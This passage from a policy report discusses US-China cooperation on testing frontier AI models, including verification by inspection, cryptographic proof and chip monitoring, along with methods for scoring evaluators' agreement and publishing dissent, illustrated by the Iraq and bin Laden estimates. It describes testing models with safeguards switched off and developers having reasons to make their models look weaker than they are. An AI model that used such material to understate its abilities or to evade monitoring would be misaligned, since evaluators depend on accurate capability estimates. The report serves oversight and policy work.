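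For this test, the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The comparison is therefore suitable for judging full ability, but for an ordinary criminal the gap between K3 and an American model could be smaller than the scores suggest, or even reversed. The estimate for K3 is also less certain than the others, because its hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few tests.

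### From exchanging methods to verified claims

Proposals for closer cooperation between rival states range from discussing evaluation methods to proving facts about a secret model. Each step along this range gives the other side more information and requires more resources.

| Step | What each side provides | What the other side can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of methods | Scoring rules, numbers of attempts, standards for reports | How to interpret the other side's published results |
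| Common reference test | Scores and transcripts from the same harmless tasks on the same open-weight model | Whether both sides' methods give the same answer |
| Reciprocal access | Temporary use of a closed model | Its own estimate of that model's ability |
| Verified claim | Evidence that a particular statement about a model is true | Whether to believe the statement, without seeing the model's secrets |

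A common reference test would help calibrate AI evaluations, as the jointly measured explosions of 1988 did for seismology. R1-0528 is an obvious candidate because anyone can download it and both sides have already tested it, getting GPQA scores that differ by 11.6 points. If they exchanged prompts, settings and answers, they would probably find the cause of the difference within weeks without revealing anything dangerous.

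Reciprocal access would be much harder to arrange. American evaluators can already run many of China's best models with the safeguards removed, so China has less to offer in return for access to a closed American model. It could offer access to models before their weights are public, or to models that Chinese companies keep private.

Verifying claims is the most ambitious step. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published in November, has American, Chinese and European authors. It first turns broad goals into checkable claims, then discusses three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Other proposals give examples of how each approach might work.

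Oversight relies on people and institutions. Inspectors might interview staff, read records or watch a test, and whistleblowers might report what a company hides. The EU, the United States and China already have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, but a scientific brief from the United Nations (2025) argues that outside checks are still needed. Oversight is the most intrusive approach, but it is the only one that could fully verify a capability estimate, because inspectors with enough access could try to get a better result themselves.

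Lawfare describes mathematical techniques that let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without revealing the data. Applied to a test, these could prove that a particular model scored 40% on a particular set of tasks, but not that the tasks were good ones or that 40% was the best the model could do.

Devices that monitor infrastructure, meaning chips and data centres, could check what kind of work the chips are doing or whether a model has changed. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* includes in a list of claims that the model running on certain chips is the one that passed certain tests. Checking that claim would verify compliance with a rule. The amount of computing used in training roughly indicates how capable a model might be, but it is no substitute for testing the model.

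| Approach | Can it verify a capability estimate? | Can it verify compliance with a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Yes, if inspectors can run their own tests | Yes, as far as their access goes |
| Proof | Only that a stated test gave a stated score | Yes, for rules that a program can check |
| Infrastructure | No, except as a place to run a test | Yes, for rules about computing or about which model is running |

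The approaches can support one another. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes special-purpose monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have inspected and that can process secrets from each. To test a closed model there, the country that owns the model could publish a digital fingerprint of its weights, and the other country could publish a fingerprint of its test. Both would load their files in encrypted form. The data centre would run the test and release only the score and the two fingerprints. Monitoring devices would later check that the model in use has the same fingerprint as the one tested.

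This would protect the owner's weights from the tester and the tester's tasks from the owner, but it would not ensure that the test elicits the model's full capabilities. The tester does not know how to get the best from an unfamiliar model, and the owner may prefer a low score. Running the test in both sides' harnesses and taking the better honest result would help. Shih and colleagues also acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

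### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI risks and warn each other about incidents, but they have not publicly agreed to test anything together.

Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the leaders' summit in May 2026, but Washington issued no matching statement at the time, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). The first round took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

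After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments published nearly identical texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments promised a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The American text uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI". The American text says the next exchange will take place by November, and the Chinese text says in November.

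Only an American account mentions testing. In a speech on 10 November, before the leaders met again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the official Chinese news agency, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included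 this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese statement promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

Neither government appears to have published a test method, a shared task or a joint result from the dialogue by December, so outsiders cannot tell whether Bessent's exchange has begun or whether Beijing understands it the way he does.

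### Obstacles, and the case for starting small

**Hazardous test items.** A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information that neither government wants the other to have. Private hacking tasks may reveal flaws that a country hopes to exploit. At first, the two sides can avoid this problem by sharing a test's format and keeping its contents secret. They might agree on how many attempts a model gets, what counts as success and how to check a judge model against human scorers. They might then practise on harmless tasks, as the international network of institutes did.

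Elicitation methods are harder to share, because a technique that improves a model's test score may also make the model more useful in an attack or a business. Few companies would give a rival something like the memory features that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The two sides could disclose the budget and the tools without the full harness, but they would then have to treat each other's low scores as weak evidence of limited capability.

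**Incentives to misstate ability.** A government may want its models to look strong to impress customers and rivals, or weak to avoid restrictions. It is hard to fake a high score on tasks the other side wrote and kept secret, but easy to produce a low one. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If the owner runs the test, a model with the ability might fail 60% of the time because the owner has little reason to try hard. A failure would then lower the outsider's estimate only to 37.5% (0.5 × 0.6 divided by 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5). If a skilled independent team ran the test and a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, a failure would lower the estimate to about 9%. A cryptographic proof that the owner's test took place would not change the 37.5% estimate.

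The people who know how to test models do not control the talks. Trade and finance officials have handled much of the public business so far, which ties AI safety to tariffs and chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened to retaliate. The Shanghai laboratory can recommend suspending a dangerous model but cannot make OpenAI do it. American testers also do not control what they publish. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. By contrast, UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model came out.

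The broader objection is that rivals in a race have no reason to be honest. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that the United States and China could work together on safeguards, and in the same remarks that "Whoever wins SI wins". A Chinese trade scholar quoted there thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead. A sceptic could add that an exchange about harmless tests would let both governments claim progress without learning anything about the models that worry them.

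People who favour narrow exchanges can answer some of these objections well. A reference test on an open-weight model does not require either side to be honest about its secret models, because each can repeat the other's work. It does not help either side in the race, since both already have the model. It would also give testers in the two countries a reason to get to know one another before an emergency. The incident channel will need similar tests, because a warning that a model "can attack hardened networks" is of little use if the two sides measure that differently. Chinese developers may be willing to take part. Staff at Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 both Western institutes have tested, co-wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) with Concordia AI, an AI safety group.

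The sceptic is still right about closed models. Agreement on R1-0528's science score would not show Beijing or Washington what the other country's unreleased models can do. A narrow exchange is still worth trying because it requires few resources and any failure would be easy to see. The governments could set a date, perhaps six months away, by which both testers must publish scores for the same two open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, along with their settings and an explanation of any gap too large to be chance. If they cannot do that, there is little point in negotiating over shared data centres.

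## Judging and reporting the result: agreement, accuracy and dissent

If American and Chinese testers publish matching scores for the same two models, both governments will be tempted to call the exchange a success, even if the scores are far too low. To judge any exercise, the commissioner needs a record of what each party believed before and after it, and eventually an outcome to compare with those beliefs.

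### Scoring agreement and accuracy separately

As in the Delphi method, each evaluator privately records an estimate and the reasons for it before any discussion. When the exercise ends, the evaluators privately answer the same question again and explain any change. Someone who took no part keeps both sets of estimates and scores them against the outcome.

The explanations matter because two evaluators can make the same change for good and bad reasons.

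| Reason for the change | What the commissioner should do |
|---|---|
| Another party found a bug or a leaked answer | Confirm the fault, then prefer the new estimate |
| Another party shared results the evaluator had not seen | Prefer the new estimate, but do not treat the two parties' estimates as independent |
| The evaluator now reads the question differently | Reword the question and ask everyone again |
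| The other estimates were higher or lower | Keep the old estimate in view, because the evaluator may only be following the group |

Suppose three evaluators predict what share of a set of hacking tasks a new model will solve. They discuss and revise their predictions, and the model then solves 62%.

| Evaluator | Before | After | Error before, in points | Error after, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
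| A | 10% | 25% | 52 | 37 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 32 | 32 |
| C | 60% | 35% | 2 | 27 |
| Average | 33% | 30% | 29 | 32 |

The range of the estimates fell from 50 points to 10, but the mean absolute error, the average distance from the true figure, rose from about 29 points to 32. Measuring only agreement would have missed this overall loss of accuracy. A became more accurate, while C gave up an estimate that had been almost exactly right.

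Averaging the squared errors, another common measure, leads to the opposite conclusion. That average falls from 1,244 to 1,041, because squaring gives so much weight to A's large original error. The commissioner should therefore choose the measure before anyone knows the outcome. The combined estimate got worse under either measure, falling from 33% to 30% when the true figure was 62%.

Estimates can also move closer for reasons unrelated to the exercise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that was asked twice, in the summer of 2025 and nine months later, to rate how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved, although the survey was not meant to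 bring the two groups together. A commissioner who wants to claim that the exercise narrowed a gap should therefore put the same questions, before and after, to a few similar evaluators who don't take part.

### False agreement: the October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on the country's weapons. They judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and thought it probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. All but one agency also judged, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991. The presidential WMD Commission reported on the failure in 2005, and its *Case Study* traces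 how the agencies came to agree.

The nuclear judgment depended mainly on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, the government's main centre of nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be for small artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

| | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
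|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Energy Department | Probably not | Yes |
| State Department | Probably not | At most, in a limited way |
| Iraq Survey Group, after the war | No evidence of it | No |

The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The CIA doubted the rocket explanation partly because the US Army's centre for expertise on conventional weapons had called the tubes a poor choice for rockets. The CIA took this unchecked opinion as confirmation of its own, but the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket.

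A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, which would have been an easy way to test whether the tubes were for rockets. The agency refused in September 2002, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. When Iraq explained that they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, and by then almost no evidence could have changed their minds.

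Some of the agreement was only that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. Every agency accepted this weaker claim, and the CIA pointed that out when it told policymakers about the dispute. Evaluators of an AI model could make the same mistake by agreeing that it "could help an attacker", which almost everyone can accept, and then letting readers take this as agreement that it probably would.

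The Energy Department doubted the main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme but still joined the consensus that it was. The department relied on weaker signs, including reports of a uranium deal with Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents. One of its analysts later told the commission that the department had not wanted to say before a war that Iraq was not rebuilding the programme, though the analyst denied any political pressure. If the agencies had privately recorded probabilities before their coordination meeting, readers might have seen how weakly the department held its view.

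The estimates of biological and chemical weapons shared a different weakness. Almost all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The foreign intelligence service that questioned him would not give the Americans direct access to him. American officials circulated almost 100 reports based on his claims. Analysts reading CIA reports from human sources often could not tell whether several reports came from one person or from several.

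Curveball's claims were about biological weapons, but they also influenced the chemical estimate. One senior analyst said the chemical specialists had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a programme. They changed direction because they thought a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. As with evaluators whose errors are correlated, adding more reports and specialists did little to correct the mistake.

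Analysts also misread satellite photographs of Iraq. The United States more than doubled its imaging of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, but the analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown, so when they saw more activity in the pictures, they thought activity in Iraq had increased. An AI evaluator who does not know that a colleague has doubled the computing power available to a model could similarly mistake the extra successes for evidence of a more capable model.

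The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. It thought their initial suspicion was reasonable, given Iraq's past deceptions, but that they had come to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. They had also leaned towards the worst case, without telling readers, because American troops might soon face those weapons. The commission thought the agencies should have been less wrong and more open about how little they knew, though it did not expect them to have worked out the whole truth.

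Among other remedies, the commission wanted official groups that would argue against the prevailing view in any direction, because it thought Team B had erred by arguing only for a harder line. Such a group would probably have helped in 2002 only if it had also been allowed to check the facts about the rocket.

### Visible disagreement: the search for bin Laden

In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers had evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but the occupant might have been another terrorist, a drug dealer or a wealthy recluse. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the probability estimates that Obama reportedly heard. The table adds the squared error of each estimate p, which is (p − 1)² because bin Laden was there. Lower errors are better.

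| Source | Probability that bin Laden was there | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team | 95% | 0.003 |
| Most of those present | About 80% | 0.04 |
| Michael Morell, a senior CIA official | 60% | 0.16 |
| Red team, with orders to question the evidence | 30% or 40% | 0.49 or 0.36 |
| Obama's own conclusion | About 50% | 0.25 |

The advisers had mostly seen the same intelligence. Morell thought they differed because of their past experience, and the mistakes over Iraq had made him cautious. Obama complained that the discussion had left him more confused instead of more certain.

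Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a decision maker should combine such estimates into a single probability. If 40% and 80% are equally credible, the chance is 60%, as it would be for someone drawing a marble from one of two urns without knowing which was which. If the higher estimate is twice as credible, the chance is ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 40%, or 67%. The equally weighted average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. They would give the red team's 40% less weight, because the team had instructions to be sceptical. Leaving it out would raise the average to 78%.

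They also want analysts to keep caution out of their probability estimates. A president can reasonably demand a high chance of success before ordering a raid, but if analysts also lower their estimate to be careful, the same caution is counted twice. The analysts of 2002 let caution push their estimate up instead, by leaning towards the worst case.

Averaging can produce a badly wrong estimate when the parties have different evidence. In one of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but someone who knew both facts should go higher than either analyst. Learning of the imports multiplied the first analyst's odds by about 8.1, and learning of the exercises multiplied the second's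 by about 12.7. If the two facts are independent, together they raise the odds from 0.053 to 5.4, which is a probability of 84%. Evaluators who have run different tests should therefore exchange results before anyone averages their estimates.

Choosing the weights is harder than doing the arithmetic. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest appointing a member of the team to judge how credible each estimate is, so the president doesn't have to. In 2002, someone in that role might have trusted the Army's rocket experts because of their title. It would be safer to ask what each party had checked.

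Decision makers also need to know whether waiting would help. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose reporting an estimate's responsiveness, meaning how far it might move within a set time. In a hypothetical case, the chance that bin Laden is in the compound is 70%. Over the next month, analysts have a 35% chance of confirming it, a 15% chance of ruling it out and a 50% chance of learning nothing. A president might well wait a month for that, but would have less reason to if the estimate could move by only ten points. An evaluator could similarly report that a better harness will be ready in three weeks and estimate how much it might change the result.

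Obama ordered the raid and it succeeded, but Friedman and Zeckhauser note in later work that this does not prove it was a reasonable risk. One outcome is also weak evidence of who the best forecaster was, because the CIA team leader would have had the worst score if the house had belonged to a drug dealer. Only a long record of forecasts can separate skill from luck. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser criticise the American agencies for not systematically keeping one.

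### How AI experts' forecasts have fared

Researchers have begun to build such a record for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. On four tests of AI progress, including the mathematics olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, because they made other mistakes, such as expecting green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did.

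The median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's. But there was no evidence that even the median beat simply extending the current trend. Whoever runs an exercise should therefore record a trend line next to the evaluators' estimates and score it too. Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to forecasters' views on the risk of extinction, so the results can't settle the disagreement about that risk.

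The institute's more recent panel underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast by scoring 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

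The experts were too pessimistic, but this result cannot show by how much. The benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2 earned its score on those from the third quarter of 2025. The institute warns that models may score lower on later sets. A reader commenting below the institute's post puts the number of problems at 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so the experts missed by about three. The 95% confidence interval for five out of 15 runs from about 12% to 62%. The reader adds that earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, though none had solved more than one.

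They may also have underestimated METR's time horizons. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at an 80% success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed. METR has broadened its tasks since then, so whoever scores the forecast will have to specify which set of tasks to use.

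Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts in another survey were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but 20 points too low on the hacking test Cybench. The author suspects that some respondents expected the test to be hard and did not extend the existing trend. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which probably describes the same survey, adds that forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. A commissioner should therefore be especially wary of low forecasts about hacking, but should not add a standard correction to every expert forecast.

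### Ways of publishing dissent

| Format | What readers learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote in an agreed estimate | Who disagrees, and with which judgment | The dissent itself, if they read only the summary |
| Range of estimates | How far apart the parties are | Who holds each view, and why |
| Minority statement | The dissenters' full argument | How likely they think they are to be right |
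| Description in the main text | That experts disagree, and the main arguments | How many hold each view, and how strongly |

During the missile gap, officials could read the dissents but the public could not. Even a dissent that reaches the right reader can have little effect if the main text sounds certain. In 2002, President Bush received a one-page summary that included the Energy and State departments' doubts about Iraq's aluminium tubes, according to *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006). But officials played down those doubts in public, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The intelligence agencies' admission that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the 1991 Gulf War appeared on page 13 of their estimate, after they had twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

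Ranges are compact but easy to misread. A range of 20% to 60% could mean that one expert says 20% and another says 60%, or that every expert thinks the answer could lie anywhere in that range. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement between experts contributed about equally to the variation in the panel's forecasts. A report should show both. It should also state probabilities as numbers, because readers could take a word like "remote" to mean one chance in ten or one in a million.

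A numerical forecast can mislead if it is reported as the answer to a different question. The panel's organisers asked what percentage of panellists would later choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress, then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. The online critique *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out the difference. Someone who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect 40% of the panel to call it something else. The institute corrected its report, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

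Minority statements let dissenters explain themselves. Senators Moynihan, Hart and Wallop each wrote one in 1978, when the Senate committee published its findings on Team B. Their statements show that they objected for quite different reasons, which a vote count would have hidden. But a long statement can make a weak case look as well supported as the majority's, so dissenters should also give a probability and say what would change it.

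The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes disagreements in its main text, where readers are less likely to overlook them than in a footnote. One such disagreement is over how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. This approach suits a broad review of research, but nobody can later score "experts disagree" as a forecast. A report on a single model should be more precise, with a combined probability on the first page, each party's estimates from before and after the exercise, and a paragraph in the dissenters' own words.

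### Inaction and the hidden minority

Publishing a disagreement can make it easier to delay action. An official or company that does not want a model restricted can point to estimates between 5% and 60%, say that the experts are divided, and ask for another study. Obama acted despite the range of estimates he heard, but he was already looking for bin Laden. An official who would prefer to do nothing may find uncertainty more convenient.

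A consensus can make a report worse if it hides a minority that is right. Suppose eight evaluators put the chance that a model is dangerous at 5%, and two put it at 60%. The median is 5% and the average is 16%. If stronger safeguards are worthwhile above 10%, the choice between median and average decides whether the model gets them. Readers who saw only the median would not know about this choice.

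Dissenters are often wrong. The Air Force's forecast of Soviet missiles was the least accurate in 1961, and the Energy Department was right about the tubes but wrong about the programme. A minority should therefore have the right to state its view in the report and to ask for a test, but not to veto the conclusion. If it names an easy test that could change the majority's estimate, the commissioner should run the test before publishing. In the dispute over the tubes, looking up the dimensions of an Italian rocket would have taken far less effort than the argument did.

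On balance, the commissioner should publish the disagreement, because readers cannot recover a dissent that a report leaves out. Published disagreement can give officials an excuse for inaction, but they can limit that by writing their decision rule in advance. If the rule is to add safeguards whenever the probability of danger exceeds 10%, evaluators who estimate 15%, 40% and 70% are far apart, but all three estimates lead to the same decision.
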